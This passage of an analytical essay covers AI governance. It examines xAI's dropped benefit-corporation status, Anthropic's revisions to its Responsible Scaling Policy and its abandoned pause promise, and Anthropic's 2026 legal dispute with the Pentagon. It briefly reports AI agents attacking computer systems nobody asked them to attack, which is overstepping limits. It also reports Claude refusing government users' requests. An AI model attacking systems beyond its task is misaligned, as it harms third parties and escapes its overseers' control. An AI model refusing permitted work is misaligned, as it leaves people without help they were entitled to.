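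xAI ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relies on a CNBC report about state records, points out that Musk was in his legal battle with OpenAI over its public mission at the time.

xAI gave up its benefit corporation status about 19 months before the scandal, so neither the images nor the 2026 investors can have caused that decision. Keeping the status might not have prevented the scandal, since a duty as weak as Delaware's would probably have had little effect at a company Musk controlled. The reporting requirement would have been more useful, because xAI would have had to report publicly on its effect on society in the year Grok produced the images. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is an ordinary Texas corporation with no such duty.

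## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Like xAI, Anthropic gave up a public commitment without a scandal forcing it to, but it did so openly and explained why. In September 2023 it had promised to stop training and releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, mainly because it feared that its competitors would carry on if it paused.

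### What the promise said

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, says that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

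Anthropic's promise to pause was worded less firmly than many people remember. The company said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's plans to go public, the policy also reserved the right to revise the commitments if other developers didn't match them. But one critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

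### How the policy changed

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise but gave Anthropic more discretion over when it applied. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, the company had to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. The new version also allowed six months of improvements to a trained model, rather than three, before a new comprehensive assessment. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now led to further testing, rather than automatically to stricter safeguards. Anthropic's reasons were that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that frequent testing took up too much of its teams' time.

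*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, a group that grades companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week of the change, and to 1.7 in October 2025. The first cut moved the company from "moderate" to "weak" and, according to the essay, was a response to Anthropic replacing measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. All three scores predate version 3.0, so they don't reflect the removal of the pause.

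Anthropic made two smaller revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy in March and May 2025. The second, version 2.2, still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)).

Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One is that a developer whose AI can greatly accelerate AI research should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

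Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer do useful work on safety. It was changing its policy in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged had "not yet arisen".

The new version added three main things:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets targets for the company's safety work. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals".
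- A Risk Report every three to six months explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, and whether their benefits justify the risks.
- Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish anything except confidential details, but they can't stop a model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to proceed. If they justify a risk partly by citing the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the financially disinterested trustees who generally elect most of the board) must also approve the report.

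The roadmap has had some effect. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But this was a research project, and it's easier to keep a promise to do research than a promise to delay a product.

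Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still current in early December.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

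Version 3.0 kept some commitment to delay. An appendix makes Anthropic's conduct depend on its rivals, and version 3.4 still includes it in some form. The table shows the three situations that version 3.0 covers and an important one that it doesn't.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close | Yes, until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
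| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, clearly has strong safeguards | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| At least one close rival is careless | No |

In the last situation, a company would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause. This situation is also fairly likely, because one careless company near the frontier is enough to create it.

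Anthropic's competitors had already allowed themselves similar flexibility. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer, saying only that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

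OpenAI's clause is the narrowest of the three because OpenAI can invoke it only after a rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic's version 3.0 has no such requirement. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether its conditions were met, so the difference may be small in practice.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some of them presumably joined Anthropic because of those promises, a choice they can't easily undo.

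GovAI was more sympathetic. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it argued that the competitive problem was real, that Anthropic hadn't weakened any existing safeguard, and that an honest policy was better than a promise nobody expected the company to keep. GovAI also warned that the many companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken their commitments too.

A simple game shows what Anthropic's argument needs in order to work. Suppose that Anthropic and one rival share a market worth 10 points, and that each can pause or race. If they make the same choice, they get 5 points each. If only one pauses, it gets 1 and the other gets 9. A catastrophe would cost each company 20 points, and its probability is 5% if both pause, 20% if only one races and 25% if both race. If both race, for example, each can expect 5 − 25% × 20 = 0 points. (All these numbers are invented.)

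| Anthropic's points, then the rival's | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic pauses | 4, 4 | −3, 5 |
| Anthropic races | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Anthropic gets more by racing whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore race and get nothing, although they could have had 4 points each if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position the same way.

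The result depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the rival is going to race anyway, Anthropic should pause when:

1 − (risk if Anthropic pauses × cost) > 5 − (risk if both race × cost)

reduction in risk × cost of catastrophe > 4

With the numbers above, pausing reduces the risk by 5 percentage points and a catastrophe means a loss of 20, so the left side is 1 and Anthropic should race. If the loss is 100 instead, the left side is 5, and Anthropic should pause even though its rival won't. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, has said he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anyone who believes that should put the loss far above 100, and then almost any reduction in risk would justify pausing alone.

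So people who take these dangers as seriously as many of Anthropic's staff do can't use lost revenue to justify racing. They need to believe that a lone pause wouldn't reduce the risk at all. Anthropic does argue in version 3.0 that such a pause "could result in a world that is less safe". If that's right, the left side of the inequality is negative and no catastrophe is bad enough to make pausing worthwhile.

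It's not obvious whether Anthropic is right. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that companies need a lead to take costly precautions, and that if the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post.) But a leading company also makes its rivals hurry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that paused could also move its researchers to safety work. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger, and Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in the answer that favors not pausing.

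The game also assumes that each company decides once, without seeing what the other does. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop its frontier training, invite others to join, and resume if they don't. Under this plan, the rival would get 5 points by racing while Anthropic paused, but only briefly. Once it expected Anthropic to resume, it would be choosing between pausing together for 4 points and racing together for none.

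Suppose a failed attempt would cost Anthropic 1 point. Compared with racing from the start, an attempt is worthwhile if:

4 × chance of success − 1 × chance of failure > 0

chance of success > 20%

Irving acknowledges that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and that companies tend not to act on that kind of evidence.

Amodei believes that rivals respond to what Anthropic does. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. This view is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a pause would not change what rivals do. The best reply is probably that most of the practices rivals copy require little sacrifice, while a pause might lose them their place in the market.

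Perhaps the rivals don't prefer racing. In July 2026 Sam Altman told reporters that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest", but a company can easily say it would like to slow down, and OpenAI had not stopped racing. If being the only company to race were worth 3 points rather than 5, each company would want to pause as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The problem would then be checking that rivals had really paused.

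Another weakness of Anthropic's argument is that any company can use it, and if every company believes it is the careful one, they will all race. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised campaigners who want AI companies to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Part of his alternative was for the more careful companies to get as far ahead as possible and then use their lead to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is functionally the same as the plan of those who openly want to dominate the technology, since both groups believe they are the good guys.

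On balance, competition justifies refusing to make an unconditional promise to stop for as long as it takes, but it is a much weaker reason not to try a short pause.

### The funding round and the ultimatum

Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month it released version 3.0 of the policy, so it would be reasonable to suspect that investors wanted the promise gone. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic's valuation is based on expected rapid growth, which a real pause would interrupt. It also notes that each time Anthropic weakened the policy, its valuation was higher than the time before.

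Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $965 billion in May 2026, so almost anything the company did in those years happened at a higher valuation than before. The essay offers no evidence that an investor asked for the change. Investors may not have needed to ask, because the company's managers knew it would have to raise more money and that falling behind would make this harder. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". His statement is good evidence of competitive pressure, but the role of investors is only a plausible inference.

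There is less reason to connect the change to the US Department of Defense's ultimatum to Anthropic that same week over military uses of its models. Anthropic had set at least one of the new roadmap's goals by 19 February, so it was already working on the new version before that week began. The Pentagon also wanted wider permission to use existing models, and removing the promise to pause wouldn't have given it that. Anthropic refused the demand, so it would be odd if it had rewritten its safety policy to please the same officials. The dispute may still have made managers more anxious about losing ground to rivals, but the policy doesn't mention the dispute.

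### Amodei's call to slow down

Within a few months, Anthropic was arguing that AI companies might need to pause together, though it would not promise to pause alone. In June it said the world should have the "option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune (2026)). Their statement said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

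Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A few days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The essay may have been partly a response to him, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

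Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic had therefore promised to pause at a time when pausing would have achieved little, and withdrew the promise less than seven months before its chief executive concluded that the industry must slow down. (In fairness, the 2023 promise was always about more capable models than those of 2023.)

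Only one of the essay's three steps was unilateral: Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The other two, agreements among companies and between governments, required others to act. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. A company in the lead might gain from an agreement that preserved everyone's position, which is a reason for someone other than that company to write the rules.

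In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei described what Anthropic would do by itself. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The table compares Anthropic's own steps with what he wants for the industry.

| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants for everyone |
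| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Yes | A legal requirement |
| Wait before a new frontier model helps to improve its successors | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first, with a regulator able to extend it |
| Slower development | A delay of at least six weeks to its next model's pre-training, the first main stage of training | Limits on the pace of the whole industry |

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei said the training delay had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

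The 14-day wait will probably achieve little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that six more generations of models will come before an AI that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would delay that AI by 84 days, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540. These figures overstate the delay, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for the same research during each wait. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and says it may get longer.

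The six-week delay is more interesting, because Anthropic had argued in February that stopping while others went ahead might be unsafe, yet it has now held up its own next model without waiting for an agreement. This suggests that short delays are affordable, at least for a company with as much cash as Anthropic. It also weakens the claim that going public made any slowdown impossible, since the delay began around the time of the flotation. The shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, so there was no immediate sign that investors objected, but one morning's trading is little evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

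Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Under the 2023 policy, the company was supposed to pause if its safeguards fell short, but now its managers can decide how much progress is enough.

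## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. They discussed two limits on military use of Claude that Anthropic would not withdraw. Three days later the government began cutting the company off. This is the main case so far of a government punishing a frontier AI company over its usage limits. It is also unusual because Anthropic's executives estimated the cost under oath.

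### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the relationship in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, and allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

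These limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

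Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very serious. He objected to mass surveillance partly because, he said, nobody had written the law with AI in mind. For example, no agency ever had enough analysts to read everything people in a large city post online, so there was little need for a law against it. A contract that allows every lawful use gives citizens little protection if the law is out of date.

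The department's position was that the law and elected officials already constrain the military, and that a supplier should not add constraints of its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. Nobody would want to do that in the middle of a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. (Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the department.)

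This is a good argument for the department to buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government soon tried to stop defence contractors from using Claude for tasks such as running their payroll, and the argument is much weaker support for that.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what the country's defence requires. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

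Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the department wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Department of Defense, six months to do so. Within hours, several agencies had begun removing Claude from their systems. A little over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced on X that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

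The ban on contractors was potentially the most damaging part. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic and also supplied the military. If Hegseth had enforced his post as written, Amazon would have had to choose between the US military and one of its largest customers.

The formal designation was narrower. Anthropic received a letter on 4 March that excluded it from supplying the department's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The department based the decision on a four-page memo Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On the morning the letter arrived, he told Amodei in an email about the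 draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

They did not reach an agreement. That week the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

The older law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The secretary must first consult the relevant officials, decide in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Anthropic challenged its designation under this law in the federal district court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

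The newer law, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies contest decisions under that act directly in the DC Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic (2026) told that court that the two designations were made under different legal authority, so a victory in San Francisco could not remove both.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
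| --- | --- | --- |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| First decision | 26 March: Judge Lin suspended all three | 8 April: the judges left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic won on most of its claims | 25 September: the government won, 2–1 |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term it considered essential |
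| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |

Judge Lin used a two-step test for retaliation. Anthropic first had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions without that speech.

She found plenty of evidence for the first step in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons it was a risk. On the second step, the government argued that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. But both limits had been in place for years, and in that time the department had given Anthropic a top secret clearance and recorded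 no supply-chain concern.

The government had also undermined its own argument by saying it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Signing the contract would not have removed that fear, so it's hard to see how refusing to sign could have caused the designation.

Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government had no evidence to the contrary. The department conceded that it had made procedural errors. The 2010 law did not authorise a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

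The DC Circuit was much more deferential. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The department and Anthropic had also disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

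The department's concern about built-in restrictions is a stronger argument than its fear of sabotage, because commanders need to know what a model will refuse to do. But the best-documented refusals are less worrying than they sound. According to Judge Lin, they happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

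Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. The law's history concerned hostile states, whereas Anthropic was a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

The two courts disagreed about motive, but the practical effects of their rulings are easier to reconcile. A dispute over a contract term can explain why the department stopped using Claude and told its contractors not to use it in military work, but not a ban on all business with Anthropic. The DC Circuit did not have to decide whether that ban was legal. After both rulings, civilian agencies could use Claude, and defence contractors could use it for work unrelated to the department.

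On 13 October Anthropic asked all the DC Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

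Anthropic would not regain the department as a customer by winning the dispute. In September the department's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and the department has since said it no longer uses the company's products.

### New restrictions in the summer

The government also put pressure on AI companies without using either law. In June 2026 Trump signed a memo that required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on. The memo addressed the danger Michael had described and applied to every supplier rather than to one.

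The same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and Indian developers lost access to them overnight, according to Constantin. For those developers, the order worked like an export control. It may have been separate from the dispute over military use, since Constantin describes it only as another way customers can lose access to a model. Without better evidence of a connection, any sales Anthropic lost because of the order should not count as a cost of the two limits. The order also came too late to affect the price investors paid in May.

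### The sworn estimates

In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, and its head of public sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described the possible losses. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* and domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse* reported their figures.

| Revenue at risk | Estimate | What would have to happen |
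| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected annual revenue tied to department contracts | More than $150 million | The designation stands |
| All revenue in 2026, narrow reading | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Customers stop using Claude only in work for the department |
| Revenue from defence contractors and similar customers | 50% to 100% of it | They drop Anthropic entirely |
| All revenue in 2026, adjusted for how customers are likely to react | "Multiple billions of dollars" | Fear spreads well beyond military work |

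The estimates vary so much because Rao's team had to guess how customers would react. A company that read the law carefully might have stopped using Claude on just one military project, while a nervous one might have dropped Anthropic altogether to protect its other government contracts.

Rao also worried about a feedback loop in which investors avoid a company that is losing customers, and customers avoid a company that is struggling to raise money. By then, Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from investors. A loss of several billion dollars would have been comparable to its total revenue to date, which was a little over $5 billion.

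Some customers did hesitate. *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* describes examples from the company's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, who identified the customers only by industry:

- A financial services company paused talks over a $15 million deal.
- Two others refused to sign deals worth $80 million together unless they could cancel for any reason.
- A grocery chain called off a sales meeting.

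A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its civilian work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts.

The delayed financial services deals total $95 million, and Anthropic may have signed some of them later. They are much better evidence than the forecasts, but the documented losses were far below "multiple billions".

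Anthropic's executives were seeking an emergency court order, so they had good reason to emphasise how badly the company would suffer. But they gave their estimates under oath, and the government produced no evidence that the estimates were wrong. The largest estimate, Rao's, was a forecast of what would happen if the government's actions stood. Judge Lin suspended most of those actions 17 days after the lawsuits began, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right.

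Outside the court case, insiders made an even larger prediction, telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting blacklist could cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. This estimate cannot be checked because it depends on contracts that Anthropic had not yet won.

Anthropic had given up revenue on principle before. It said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. That is about equal to the narrow estimate of what the two limits put at risk, so its managers had already shown they would accept a loss of this size.

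### What investors and cloud companies did

Many of Anthropic's investors said nothing in public. One told Semafor that speaking up might make the government angrier (*Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*). Another said Anthropic had asked investors for silence, so their silence doesn't necessarily mean they disapproved of its position. Amazon declined to comment.

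Investors were more active in private than in public. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes them rushing to limit the damage from the dispute. One major investor told Rao that the department had asked several of the investor's other portfolio companies about their use of Claude, which left those companies unsure whether they could keep using it.

The large technology companies mostly worked through trade groups. On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, sent a letter expressing concern about using a supply-chain designation in a contract dispute, without naming Anthropic. The council later joined a court brief on Anthropic's side, as did a separate group of investors that included Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Working through the council was a cautious way for Amazon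 to help, because it had military contracts to protect as well as a stake in Anthropic. Amazon also had a direct interest in defeating a rule that could have stopped it from serving Anthropic.

A few investors had stronger views. One who spoke to Fortune (2026) had backed Anthropic because they believed language models would succeed only if people could trust them. At the other extreme, 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The firm's connections make it an atypical investor, and Anthropic easily replaced the money.

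### The valuations before and after

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, before the government acted, and at $965 billion in May, while the litigation was still going on. Its annualised revenue also rose very quickly.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | |
| February 2026 | Probably between $9 billion and $19 billion | $380 billion |
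| 5 March | More than $19 billion | |
| 6 April | More than $30 billion | |
| May | $47 billion | $965 billion |

The March figure comes from BingX's *Anthropic annual revenue races past $19 billion* (2026) and the April one from Outlook Business (2026). Over 1,000 business customers were each spending at least $1 million a year by April, twice as many as in February.

Revenue growth explains the whole increase in the valuation. In February, investors paid somewhere between 20 times annualised revenue ($380 billion ÷ $19 billion) and 42 times ($380 billion ÷ $9 billion). In May they paid 20.5 times, so the multiple stayed about the same or fell. A lower multiple could mean that the dispute had made investors nervous, but investors often pay lower multiples as a company grows, because doubling $47 billion of revenue is much harder than doubling $9 billion.

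At May's ratio of valuation to revenue, losing the $150 million tied directly to the department would have lowered Anthropic's valuation by about $3 billion, or 0.3%. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion a year, the reduction would have been about $62 billion, or 6%. The valuation rose by $585 billion between the two rounds, so even the larger loss would have been hard to detect.

### Did the dispute harm Anthropic?

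The dispute may have done Anthropic little harm. Before the designation, the company had expected public sector revenue to approach $500 million in 2026, which was less than 2% of its annualised revenue in April. Losing all of it would have little effect on the company's total revenue. The Department of Defense was a small customer, though a politically important one.

The government argued in court that Anthropic's rising valuation was a reason not to grant a permanent injunction. Judge Lin replied that the company had done well because her March order had restored its position. The May valuation is therefore weak evidence that the government's actions were harmless. Trump's order and the ban on contractors were in force for only four weeks, and by May investors were valuing a company that could still buy computing from Amazon and sell to nearly everyone except the military. There was no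 funding round in March, when the wider ban was still a threat, so there is no valuation from that month to measure how frightened investors were.

Alternatively, the dispute may have harmed Anthropic, but growth hid the loss. If the dispute had driven away customers worth $2 billion a year by early April, annualised revenue would have been $32 billion without it, and would have grown by 68% in a month rather than 58%. Outsiders could not have known that growth would otherwise have been higher.

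This is almost certainly true to some extent, because Anthropic lost the department's business and at least one partner switched to a competitor. It is much harder to say whether the hidden loss was closer to $200 million or $2 billion. The loss may also have grown since May. After the DC Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome wrote in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors should assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor might eliminate them even though the law doesn't require it.

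A third possibility is that the dispute helped Anthropic by winning trust. Smith said some customers respected a company that "demonstrates its principles" (Miami Herald), and some ChatGPT users switched to Claude after OpenAI signed its own military contract. Banks and hospitals might also like a supplier that keeps to its terms under pressure.

But Smith's job is to sell Claude, and in March he had told a court that customers were showing "deep distrust" of being associated with Anthropic. He may have been right both times, about different customers. The timing casts more doubt on this reading, because annualised revenue had already more than doubled by 5 March, only six days after Hegseth's post, and large companies rarely choose a new supplier that quickly. BingX attributes the growth to greater use of Claude and products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Most of the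 growth probably had little to do with the Pentagon dispute.

Better evidence would compare customers who had military contracts with otherwise similar customers who didn't. Suppose the first group's spending on Claude grew by 40% between February and May, and the second group's by 90%. If both would have grown equally fast without the dispute, the first group spent 26% less than it otherwise would have:

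1 − (1.40 ÷ 1.90) = 26%

If the government's actions caused the gap, it should have opened after 27 February, narrowed after Judge Lin's order on 26 March, and widened again after the DC Circuit's ruling on 25 September. If it grew steadily throughout, the cause was probably something else, such as a competitor selling a better product to defence companies.

This comparison would miss any increase in trust that affected both groups. To find that, Anthropic could look at why new customers said they chose Claude, whether the company began to beat OpenAI more often when both competed for a contract, and whether customers who mentioned the dispute spent more than they had planned. Anthropic probably has much of this information, but it has little reason to publish results that would help the government's lawyers or worry its investors.

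On the public evidence, the dispute ended nearly all of Anthropic's military business and delayed some commercial deals, but had done little damage to the company as a whole by May. The evidence that the company benefited greatly is weak. The courts never let Hegseth's original ban take full effect, so none of this shows that Anthropic could have survived it without serious damage.

### What Anthropic changed, and what it kept

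Anthropic made several concessions. Before the talks failed, it had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and afterwards it offered to keep supplying the military during the transition. It also published an apology from Amodei for the tone of a leaked message to staff, in which he called the safeguards in OpenAI's military deal "safety theater".

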